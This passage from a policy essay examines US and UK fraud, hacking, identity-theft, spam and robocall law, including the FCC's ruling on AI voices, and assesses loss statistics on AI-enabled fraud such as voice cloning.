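- The lie must concern the transaction itself. In *United States v. Regent Office Supply Co.* (1970), stationery salesmen got past secretaries by inventing a mutual friend, or by saying that the stationery had belonged to a friend who had died. They told the truth about the goods and the price, and the Second Circuit held that this was not mail fraud.
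- The lie must be capable of affecting the value of what changes hands. In *United States v. Sadler* (2014), a woman lied to drug distributors about who would receive the pills she bought, but she paid the full price. The Sixth Circuit overturned her wire fraud conviction.
- The defendant must intend some economic harm.

Two years later, in *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court rejected the condition about economic harm. The condition about value is now doubtful too, because the Court listed *Sadler* on the side of the circuit split that it rejected. The rule in *Regent* may survive as part of materiality, because a lie that only gets a customer to listen to a salesman may not influence the decision to buy.

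The defendants in *Kousisis* warned that their convictions would threaten fair notice and the states' control of ordinary crime. The Court answered that materiality is a "demanding" requirement, and that a rule against deliberately lying to get someone's money does not catch people unawares. It added that Congress can narrow the statute if it is too broad.

This is convincing for someone who lies about what he is selling, but less so for smaller lies, because the Court left the test for materiality open. Thomas, who joined the majority, warned that only a demanding test kept the statute from becoming "nearly limitless". Gorsuch quoted Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a penal code for India in the 1830s and saw that if the law punished every deceit for gain, "thousands of buyers and sellers" would be criminals.

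### Too many fraud laws

In *Time to Prune the Tree, Part 2*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Larkin and Seibler (2016) argue that there are too many federal fraud statutes. They cite one count of 92 statutes in Title 18 that use the word "fraud" or a variant of it, and another of 325 federal provisions with criminal penalties for fraud. They want Congress to repeal the superfluous ones and rely on mail and wire fraud, which they think cover all fraud worth prosecuting federally.

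Their main argument is that overlapping laws let prosecutors stack charges, and they illustrate it with an invented admissions officer. By counting incomplete applications, he reports online that his college accepts 10 per cent of applicants, when the true figure is 50 per cent. The college rises in the rankings, and as a result 150 students enrol and 12 banks lend to them at a discount. If each student and each bank is a separate victim, he has committed 162 frauds. Charging each as both mail and wire fraud makes 324 counts. Adding bank fraud and fraud against the government brings the total to 648, which doubles if prosecutors also charge the college.

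The example only weakly supports repealing the specialised laws, because half of the 648 charges against the officer come from the two statutes that Larkin and Seibler would keep. The figure of 162 also depends on counting victims, whereas courts count mailings and transmissions. If Congress repealed the specialised laws without changing how courts count charges, prosecutors would still have many to stack.

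Their advice on new laws is easier to accept. They ask Congress to stop passing a fraud statute whenever someone commits a new kind of fraud, and they cite the law professor Ellen Podgor, who jokingly asked whether the many swindles involving Beanie Babies, a collectible soft toy, called for a Beanie Baby fraud law. On this point, critics of broad federal power agree with those who defend the general statutes for their breadth.

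### The case for leaving fraud undefined

The oldest defence of the statutes is that a precise definition of fraud would tell swindlers what to avoid. Larkin and Seibler cite William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, who praised legislators for not laying down "minute rules" about what counts as fraud. They also quote *Kugler v. Romain* (1971), in which New Jersey's highest court explained that courts had always declined to define fraud because people keep inventing new schemes. The argument has force, and a narrower definition would have freed the bond sellers in *Durland*. But Blackstone's remark comes from his volume on civil wrongs, and *Kugler* was a civil suit. When a criminal court extends the meaning of fraud, the defendant may go to prison rather than just have to pay money, so an open definition has to come with some other protection for defendants.

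Defenders of the fraud statutes argue that the intent requirement protects people from vagueness, because someone who means to cheat another person out of money knows that he is doing wrong, even if he has never read section 1343. The majority in *Skilling* made a version of this argument. It works well for property fraud, which most people understand, but badly for honest services fraud, because a person can't knowingly violate a right that nobody has defined. It also doesn't restrain a prosecutor who is choosing among thousands of people who did mean to deceive.

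The record of narrow laws also supports the case for broad fraud statutes. Until 1963, Indiana had separate offences for cheating hotelkeepers, fraudulently disposing of mortgaged "swine, sheep or cattle", putting fake coins in vending machines and fraudulently obtaining a place at a tourist camp. Larkin and Seibler quote a law journal's complaint that the penalties varied because of "insignificant artificial distinctions". Indiana then replaced these and other provisions with a unified law. The old provisions show that a list of particular frauds can become arbitrary, but they are not evidence that many swindlers escaped. Joseph Ware's 1866 complaint about the gap in state laws on false pretences is better evidence of that.

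### What the open choice of medium adds

The complaints about notice and about civil wrongs arise almost entirely from the phrase "scheme to defraud". The words about wires cause little of the uncertainty, since hardly anyone can claim to be surprised that they cover email. The complaints would remain even if Congress limited the offence to letters. They would also apply to a new AI offence that used the same phrase, and that offence might add doubts about what counts as AI.

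The breadth of the medium does contribute to the other two complaints. In 1952, a swindler who met his victim in a bar might never use an interstate wire. A similar swindler today probably sends a message or takes an electronic payment, so federal prosecutors can choose from a much larger share of ordinary frauds, with more possible counts in each. Congress could address both complaints without changing the definition of fraud, for example by requiring a minimum loss or by allowing one count per scheme instead of one per message.

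The Supreme Court has mostly tried to protect the states through the property requirement instead. Smith argues in *Fraud and Federalism* that this has worked poorly. The same interest may count as property when a company holds it but only as regulation when a state does, and prosecutors can sometimes get around the limit by naming a private victim. He also observes that the Court's reversals over the meaning of property have involved a state body or official. Those cases raised disputes about how a state governs itself, which a case about a stolen pension would not.

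Smith describes two accounts of how the statute became so broad. Some scholars blame twentieth-century prosecutors for stretching a modest law aimed at city swindlers. Others, whom Smith finds convincing, think the text was unusually broad from the start. The second account fits the wording of the 1909 amendment better than it fits the wording of the original act.

### A cloned voice and a sales pitch

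A man who imitates an employer's voice on the phone to take $50,000 from the company's bookkeeper cannot plausibly claim he lacked notice that this was a crime. He knows he is stealing, and the theft is more than a civil wrong. He could argue that a state should prosecute him instead of the federal government, but if he called from Ohio and she works in Indiana, the police in either state would have trouble investigating alone. At most, he can fairly object to the number of counts if he phoned her many times.

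An AI agent's sales talk is a harder case. Suppose a company has an agent sell accounting software by telephone, and its managers approve the script, so people clearly intended what it says. If the agent calls the product the smartest accounting software in the world, that is puffery, a boast too general for anyone to rely on, and courts do not treat it as fraud. If the agent claims that the software files tax returns when it does not, the managers have committed an ordinary fraud. If the agent falsely says that the customer's accountant recommended the call, it is telling the same kind of lie as in *Regent*, which is probably still not a crime.

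Now suppose it falsely says that the price will double at midnight. Many buyers would care, so the lie could be material if the test is what a reasonable person would consider important. But the customer gets working software at the price he agreed to, and the deadline is arguably not the essence of that bargain. According to SCOTUSblog, the government is unlikely to retreat from the essence test, which it endorsed in *Kousisis*. That would help the managers, though the government's position doesn't bind the courts.

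Here the complaints about notice and about civil wrongs both have some force. Sellers invented deadlines long before they used software, and state consumer protection law already deals with many such claims. The agent also makes the complaint about prosecutors' choices more serious. A human salesman's exaggerations on the phone mostly go unrecorded, but an agent can repeat the midnight deadline on a million calls and leave a transcript of each one, so a prosecutor who disliked the company could easily find evidence. An offence that named AI agents would not help the managers decide whether to approve the line, since they would still need to know how much a lie has to matter to count as fraud.

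## How offences written for one technology have aged

Legislatures have often written offences around new technologies. The 1889 list of swindles, which some courts read as narrowing the mail fraud statute, was an early example. Since the 1980s, the United States and Britain have passed laws on hacking, identity theft, spam and automated phone calls. Over those decades, judges have interpreted these laws while engineers have changed the equipment they describe. By contrast, Britain has also passed a fraud law that names no medium.

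### Breaking into computers

In 1984 Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold began using other people's identification numbers and passwords to explore Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom. They altered some of the data and got into the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. English law had no offence of breaking into a computer, so prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 with making a "false instrument".

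The Act was nearly new and already mentioned electronics. Its definition of an instrument included any disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored", and it treated fooling a machine as equivalent to fooling a person. But the two men had not forged a disc, so the prosecution had to argue that the false instrument was the part of Prestel's computer that briefly held a password while the system checked it. A jury convicted them, and the judge fined them a total of £1,350.

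In *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the Court of Appeal's decision to quash the convictions. The Court of Appeal had called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act they did not fit. The Lords agreed, reasoning that a machine that deletes information almost at once has not recorded or stored it in the ordinary sense of those words.

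Because existing offences left a gap, the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, recommended new ones in 1989, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Act's basic offence is using a computer intending to access a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. Parliament took the Commission's advice not to define "computer".

Congress had acted sooner, for much the same reason, passing a first computer crime law in 1984 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. The Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a series of highly publicised hacks had shown that theft and trespass laws were poorly suited to crimes that did not deprive a computer's owner of property in the traditional sense.

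The American law does define "computer", as a high-speed data processing device, but excludes an "automated typewriter or typesetter" and a hand-held calculator. Those exclusions look dated now, but they have not kept the Act from covering new machines. Its main ban on obtaining information originally protected only certain financial information. Congress later extended it to any information on any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which now covers at least every computer connected to the internet.

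In *United States v. Kramer* (2011), the Eighth Circuit held that even a basic mobile phone, used only for calls and texts, was a computer under this definition. The federal sentencing guidelines use the same definition in a rule that increases the sentence for using a computer to entice a minor, and the ruling added more than two years to Kramer's sentence. A penalty enhancement for using AI could become similarly broad. If every phone and email program contains some AI, the enhancement will apply to nearly every fraud.

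Most of the trouble with the hacking laws came from the word "authorized", which has little to do with technology. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what was an FBI sting. He used his own valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with exceeding "authorized access". The Act defines this offence as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain".

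The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because it read the word "so" in the statute's definition more narrowly than the government did. The government thought the word covered every limit on the circumstances in which someone may obtain information, including an employer's rule about purposes. The Court thought it referred only to the method already mentioned in the definition, which was obtaining the information by using a computer. On the Court's reading, an employee who may open a folder commits no offence by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by opening a folder that is closed to him. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test and noted that Congress had removed a reference to the user's purposes from the 1984 law. It added that on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be a criminal, and so might someone who embellished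 an online dating profile.

The law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, points out that the Court did not explain how someone must bypass a gate to break the law, so it is still unclear whether a written prohibition counts as a closed gate or whether there must be a technical barrier such as a password.

British courts had already dealt with the same dispute. In 1997 the High Court held that two police officers had not broken the 1990 Act by getting car registration details from a police database for private purposes. Two years later the House of Lords held that an American Express employee could break it by opening customers' accounts outside her assigned work, although the system let her open them. Courts applying any law of trespass have to decide what permission covers, so they would have faced this question even if neither Act had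 mentioned computers.

One offence in the British Act originally punished unauthorised "modification" of a computer's contents. This wording covered viruses but did not clearly cover attacks that only flood a server with traffic. When a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails, a judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court reversed that decision in 2006, and Parliament rewrote the offence the same year to cover acts that impair a computer's operation.

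Neither Act would help much against the man in Ohio who phones a bookkeeper imitating her employer's voice. The American Act covers fraud by unauthorised access, but the bookkeeper opens the company's account herself, with her own password, so he has not broken into anything.

### Two more years for identity theft

Congress created the offence of aggravated identity theft in 2004, mainly because it thought that identity thieves, who were already committing other federal crimes, were being punished too lightly. The new section added a mandatory two years in prison for anyone who uses another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority "during and in relation to" one of a long list of felonies, including mail and wire fraud. It covers a method rather than a specific technology, but it is the closest federal precedent for adding prison time when someone uses AI to commit fraud.

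The definition of a means of identification has aged well. It covers names, account numbers and unique biometric data, and lists "voice print" as an example, so a prosecutor can at least argue from the text that it covers a cloned voice. It does not cover an invented person. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must know that the identity belongs to a real person.

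The words "uses" and "in relation to" caused more difficulty. David Dubin helped run a psychological testing company that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One claim, reimbursed at 338 dollars in total, overstated the qualifications of the employee who had tested a patient. Because the bill included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft. The trial judge said that this did not seem to be an identity theft case, but a precedent obliged him to let the conviction stand.

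In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that using a patient's Medicaid number was aggravated identity theft if it helped the fraud in some way. Under that reading, a lawyer who rounded 2.9 hours up to 3 and billed her client electronically would face two extra years in prison. The majority held that misuse of the identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. As a rule of thumb, it asked whether the lie concerned who was involved. A pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name meets that test by lying about who is opening it, but an ambulance company that exaggerates its mileage does not, because it lies about how it served a real patient.

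Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the section was hopelessly vague. He imagined a restaurant that charges a customer's card for a dish he never ordered, then for three, then for a Boeing 737, and asked when overcharging becomes identity theft. The majority answered that close cases are common in criminal law. The test works fairly well for the bookkeeper's caller, because his central lie is about who he is.

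The test in *Dubin* would be much harder to apply to an enhancement for using AI. Suppose one swindler clones a voice and another asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a begging letter. Both have used AI in relation to a fraud. A court would probably ask whether the AI played a key part, but it could not use the same rule of thumb as in *Dubin*, because most people who use AI to cheat someone are not lying about AI. The legislature would have to specify which uses deserve the extra punishment.

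A vague enhancement also helps prosecutors before trial. The majority observed that they could threaten any defendant considering trial with two more years. This may partly explain why federal courts sentenced roughly a thousand people a year under the section in the late 2010s.

### Junk email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 mostly regulates honest advertisers, for example by requiring them to let people unsubscribe. Its criminal part, section 1037 of Title 18, punishes ways of disguising where bulk commercial email comes from, including sending it through a hijacked computer, falsifying the header that records its origin, and registering accounts under false names to send it. The section applies only to people who send more than 100 messages in a day, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The maximum sentence of five years applies only to repeat offenders and those who send the email to further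 another felony.

Congress was filling a partial gap. Wire fraud already covered a spammer who advertised pills that he never sent, but one who sent real pills and hid his address was harder to charge, because his customers got what they paid for and everyone else lost only time. If he hijacked someone's computer, though, that was already a crime under the 1986 hacking law.

Congress defined an email address as a user name or mailbox plus a reference to an internet domain. That wording was broad enough for a federal court in California to apply it to messages inside a social network in *MySpace v. Wallace* (2007), a civil case. But much junk messaging has since moved to text messages and chat services, some of which use only a phone number.

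Judging by the small number of published decisions, prosecutors seem to use section 1037 rarely, and often alongside older charges. In 2007 a California jury convicted Jeffrey Goodin under the section for sending emails that posed as messages from AOL's billing department and asked for card details. It also convicted him of wire fraud, which carries four times the maximum sentence. In 2022 executives of the advertising company Adconion pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the section after prosecutors had also charged them with wire fraud over hijacked blocks of internet addresses. The narrower law was useful in that case as a lesser charge the two sides could settle on.

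In 2004 a jury convicted Jeremy Jaynes under Virginia's own spam law of sending tens of thousands of emails with false routing information, and he received nine years in prison. The Virginia Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2008 because the statute did not require the emails to be commercial or fraudulent, so it also criminalised anonymous political and religious messages, which the First Amendment protects. A ban on cloned voices that did not require an intent to cheat would risk the same objection.

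### The dialler and the voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts robocalls, whether or not the caller lies. It is chiefly a civil law, and recipients can sue for 500 dollars a call, or up to 1,500 dollars if the caller broke the law deliberately. The Act bears on AI because it describes the restricted calls in two ways that have aged very differently. Without the recipient's consent, a caller may not phone a mobile using either an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

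Congress defined the dialling system by its mechanism, as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. In 1991 such machines could dial emergency lines at random or tie up every line in an office whose numbers ran in sequence. But callers later switched to lists of people they wanted to reach, and software that works from a list does not need to generate numbers.

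Noah Duguid kept receiving texts from Facebook warning him that someone had logged in to his account, though he had never had one. He sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, arguing that in its definition of an autodialler, "using a random or sequential number generator" applied only to the verb "produce", so that a system which merely stored numbers and dialled them was covered. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that the phrase followed both "store" and "produce" and naturally applied to both. It added that his reading would make virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialler. Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology". The Court replied that, even if so, it could not rewrite the Act to update it, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor remarked that his "quarrel is with Congress", as quoted in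 the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2021).

Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* also describes such generators as obsolescent. Svoboda, Kenneally and Kolesa (2021), in *Facebook v. Duguid*, call for a more adaptable statute but think both sides exaggerated the decision's likely effects. The decision did not legalise robocalls, partly because the ban on artificial voices applies however the caller dials.

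The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" describes what the person who answers hears, and it has aged better. On 8 February 2024, weeks after thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call imitating President Joe Biden's voice, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial". According to an article on JD Supra, it reasoned that "a person is not speaking them". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the restrictions still apply when a live agent operates the voice so that he appears to be the one talking. It is less clear whether they apply when a man speaks into a microphone and software changes his voice into someone else's, since a person is then speaking in real time.

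Six months later, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed a definition of AI itself, along with a rule that callers announce when a call is AI-generated. The definition covered any tool that produces a voice or text "using computational technology or other machine learning". Read literally, this would include a 1990s program that read out a typed appointment reminder. The FCC asked whether the definition was too broad or too narrow, and whether it needed one at all, given that "artificial or prerecorded voice" already applied. But it also recognized that without a definition, callers would not know which calls they had to announce.

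The FCC's ruling on AI voices has less authority than it had in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case about junk faxes, which turned on the FCC's view that "telephone facsimile machine" in the 1991 Act did not cover faxes received through an online service. The justices held six to three that trial courts must interpret the statute for themselves and give the agency's view only appropriate respect, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The law firm Troutman expects defendants to challenge the AI ruling because it is debatable whether a copy of a real human voice is artificial. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that callers who use AI voices still need consent.

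They probably do, because the ordinary meaning of "artificial" is on the FCC's side. But courts have begun to trim the law around the ruling:

- *Which part of the call counts.* In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the restriction applies only if the call begins with a prerecorded message, as Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*, report. A trial court in Illinois had ruled the previous October, in a case described in Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, that a recording which interrupted a live conversation did not break the law. A caller might therefore try having a human say hello before a cloned voice takes over.
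- *What consent means.* The FCC required written consent for telemarketing with artificial or recorded voices. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) reports that an appeals court has rejected that rule, because the Act does not mention writing.
- *What a call is.* In July 2026, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*, an appeals court decided that people cannot sue over unwanted texts under the section that protects the do-not-call list.

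The FCC could also relax the restriction. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the agency to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, in calls to mobile phones without consent. As of 20 October 2026, the day after public comment closed, the FCC had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

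Even at its broadest, the voice restriction is poorly suited to fighting fraud. It covers calls to mobile phones, homes and a few special lines, such as those in hospital rooms, but not calls to an ordinary office landline. The man in Ohio might therefore not violate it if he calls the bookkeeper on her desk phone.

### A fraud law that names no medium

Before 2007, English law had a collection of deception offences that named no technology but still went out of date. Each required a different result, such as obtaining property, obtaining services or avoiding a debt, and prosecutors who picked the wrong offence could lose the case.

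In *R v Preddy* (1996), the House of Lords held that men who had lied on mortgage applications had not obtained property "belonging to another", because the lenders had paid by bank transfer. A transfer reduces the lender's claim on its own bank and gives the borrower's side a new claim on a different bank, so nothing that belonged to the lender reaches the borrower. Within months, Parliament created an offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception. A long-standing view that only a human mind can be deceived also made it doubtful whether someone who typed a stolen card number into a website had deceived anybody.

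The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, replaced these offences with a single crime of fraud. The most common way to commit it is to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to gain money or other property or to cause someone else a loss. The offender must know that the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading. As with the American scheme to defraud, nobody has to believe the lie or lose anything by it. But the prosecutor does not have to prove that the fraud involved a letter or a wire communication. The maximum sentence is ten years.

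Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine. The Act covers representations submitted in any form to a system or device "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human intervention. Its explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The provision would also cover someone who plays a cloned voice to a bank's voice-recognition system, or who sends a false invoice to an AI agent that pays a company's bills. The American mail and wire fraud statutes have no such provision.

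The Act also makes it an offence, again with a maximum sentence of ten years, to make or supply an "article" knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending that someone will use it that way. Articles include programs and electronic data. In 2023 a London court sentenced Tejay Fletcher to more than 13 years for this and related crimes. He had run iSpoof, a website that let swindlers display a bank's number when they phoned its customers. Parliament did not have to amend the Act to cover number spoofing. A company that sells a general voice-cloning program would not be guilty merely because some customers use it for fraud.

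David Ormerod, a leading criminal law scholar, asked in 2007 whether the Fraud Act 2006 had criminalised lying, an objection familiar from the American debate. Because the offence requires no loss, much depends on the word "dishonestly". The Act does not define it, and juries judge it by the standards of ordinary decent people.

Official reviews have been favourable. The Ministry of Justice told Parliament in 2012 that the Act had largely met its aims and that prosecutors found it simpler than the old law. A House of Lords committee examined the Act again in 2022, with a focus on digital fraud, in *Fighting Fraud: Breaking the Chain*. It found the Act broadly sound and put most of the blame on weak enforcement and on telephone and technology companies that did too little to stop fraud. It also asked the government to consult on a separate offence of identity theft and supported making companies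 liable for failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament did in 2023 for large organisations.

These reviews are decent evidence that the Act's wording has not hindered prosecutors. They are weaker evidence on whether the Act is fair to defendants, since prosecutors like a broad offence. Fraud remained common despite the good drafting, and the committee reported that it made up about two-fifths of all crime against individuals in England and Wales.

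### Comparing the laws

| Law | Was the gap real? | Is the wording outdated? | How often do prosecutors use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall law (US, 1991): autodialler | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever; enforcement is mostly by private lawsuit |
| Robocall law (US, 1991): artificial voice | Yes | Not so far | As above |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US, 1986) | Yes | No, but courts still dispute what "authorized" means | Far less than wire fraud |
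| Computer Misuse Act (UK, 1990) | Yes, as *Gold* showed | Partly; Parliament rewrote one offence in 2006 | A few dozen cases a year |
| Criminal part of the spam law (US, 2003) | Partly | Partly | Seldom |
| Aggravated identity theft (US, 2004) | Only as to punishment | No, but too broad until *Dubin* | Often |
| Fraud Act (UK, 2006) | Yes | No | Thousands of cases a year |

Judging by the table, how much detail a definition contains seems to matter at least as much as whether it mentions a machine. The clearest failure is the definition of an autodialler, which Congress tied to a component. "Computer" and "artificial voice" are also technological terms, but they are loose enough to cover new equipment. The old English deception offences named no technology and still failed, because they rested on detailed assumptions about what it means to obtain property.

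That is a reasonable hypothesis, but seven rows cannot establish it, because legislatures did not choose these subjects at random. They acted on hacking after existing law had visibly failed, and on spam after years of public annoyance, so these laws cover technologies that had already caused an outcry. Nobody can observe how American courts would have dealt with spam if Congress had left it to the wire fraud statute. Laws that worked without much dispute also leave fewer appeals to study.

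Prosecution counts are ambiguous too. Prosecutors seldom use the spam law, perhaps because it was unnecessary, because wire fraud carries a longer sentence, or because the spam law deterred the commercial spammers it was meant for. The heavy use of aggravated identity theft charges may show that Congress found a real problem, but prosecutors would find the mandatory two-year sentence useful in plea bargaining either way.

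The decisions are also not independent of one another. The Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*, *Dubin* and *Ciminelli* within about two years, and each time it read the statute more narrowly than the government did. *Ciminelli* concerned the wire fraud statute, which is not specific to computers or stolen identities. The Court was reading federal criminal law narrowly in general, so the government's losses in *Van Buren* and *Dubin* cannot be attributed to the specialised nature of the statutes in those cases.

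A better test would compare similar places that adopted different laws at different times. American states could provide one if some passed AI fraud offences while their neighbours relied on ordinary fraud law, and researchers tracked what happened to comparable complaints in each. Even that would take years, because the meaning of a new definition becomes clear only after someone has been charged, convicted and heard on appeal.

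## What loss figures and experiments show about AI-enabled fraud

AI might let swindlers commit more of the frauds they already know, and it might also make new ones possible, including deceptions that no person planned. The difference matters to legislatures because more of the old frauds would mainly call for more investigators or heavier sentences, while a new kind of fraud may need a new offence. Annual loss figures are of limited help because, among the main American and British series, only the FBI's counts AI-enabled fraud separately, and only from 2025.

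### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses totalled $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 per cent) "AI Related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3 per cent).

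The label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so it misses victims who never realised that software had written the messages or produced the voice. It can also include frauds that used AI only as a selling point. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee for an advocacy group, describes swindlers who falsely claim that AI will trade cryptocurrency for their investors, which they can do without using AI at all. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million, so such cases could be a large part of the total, but the FBI does not separate them.

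The FBI points out that all investment frauds together cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims did not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the comparison is not evidence for it, because the frauds that victims did not link to AI may not have involved any.

AI-labelled complaints report larger losses, about $39,900 each compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Part of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud makes up a fifth of the AI-labelled complaints but only 7 per cent of the whole. Dividing losses by complaints within each type gives a less consistent picture:

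| Type of fraud | Loss per complaint, all | Loss per complaint, AI-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and false friendship | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Posing as a government official | $24,600 | $27,200 |

The category closest to the call to the Indiana bookkeeper is business email compromise, in which a swindler poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to pay him. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mention AI, so one or two very large thefts could explain the high average loss. Victims also reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Yet when a senator pressed four voice-cloning companies to do more against scammers, the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice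 Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* cited the whole $893 million.

### The series that do not count AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, runs a larger database. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts its 2025 total at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million and just over $12 billion. It breaks these down by type of fraud, contact method and payment method, but gives no figure for AI. The database includes complaints from the FBI, so adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some complaints twice.

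At the same hearing, Bagdoyan (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office that the government has no single estimate of scams or their cost (*Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*). According to Compliance Alliance's *There's No I in Team but There's a Big One in Interagency*, one reason is that the FBI relies heavily on victims' descriptions instead of set categories for scams.

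Losses reported to the FBI were already growing quickly before ChatGPT existed, rising 97 per cent from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021. They rose by 81 per cent over the next two years and by 67 per cent over the two after that. Winters quotes these totals, but they fit poorly with his claim that losses "absolutely exploded" once generative AI became commercially available. The increases grew in dollars, and growth might have slowed more without AI, but the growth rate did not rise when the technology arrived.

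In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts £1.28 billion stolen from the customers of its member firms in 2025, up 4 per cent, in 4.06 million cases, up 11 per cent. It has no AI category either, but losses fell in the two kinds of fraud where a cloned voice ought to help most. Losses to "CEO fraud", the British name for the kind of fraud in the bookkeeper's case, fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021, and losses to people posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Losses to investment and romance scams reached record highs of £221.5 million and £39.2 million.

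This does not mean that voice cloning fails, because banks now check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee, and that check can stop a payment however convincing the caller was. Victims of investment fraud can take years to notice, so some of the frauds behind the record losses began well before 2025. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports that firms handling direct payments from bank accounts see fraud growing roughly in line with payments and becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally", though it calls this feedback anecdotal.

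### Frauds that nobody reports

All these totals leave out losses that victims don't report. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows how much estimates of the true figure depend on guesswork. One study compared the victims named in nine FTC cases with the complaints on file. It found that 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 per cent where it was higher.

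In 2024 people reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. The FTC's upper estimate of $195.9 billion assumes that only 2 per cent of the smaller losses and 6.7 per cent of the larger ones are reported, which would put the true totals at about $7.7 billion and $188 billion. But those rates come from nine cases, none of which had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93 per cent of the money reported. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, the total would be only $31.3 billion.

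The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026) cites an estimate of 15 million American victims in 2025. Compared with the FTC's 3 million reports, that estimate would suggest that up to a fifth of victims complain, several times the rate in the nine cases.

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking a sample of the public. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated from its crime survey that there were 4.2 million frauds against people in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31 per cent. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) puts the figure for the year to September 2025 at over 4 million, or 45 per cent of the crime the survey measures. These estimates are better evidence of how common fraud is, but victims cannot report that a voice was artificial if they did not realise it was.

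The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses to AI fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025. That is about 7.1 times the FBI's AI figure, the same ratio as between the group's estimate for all online crime and the FBI's total. The $6.3 billion therefore seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up, not a separate measurement of AI fraud. The scaling assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to complain as other victims, and it also multiplies any bait cases in the FBI's figure by about seven.

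Companies that sell fraud detection publish more dramatic numbers. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describe a 62 per cent rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions. They write that criminals use AI to refine their attacks, but they don't count how often. UK Finance's count of confirmed cases in which a victim authorised the payment rose by 7 per cent. Both figures could be right if banks blocked most of the extra attempts, but outsiders cannot check what BioCatch's software classifies as an attempt.

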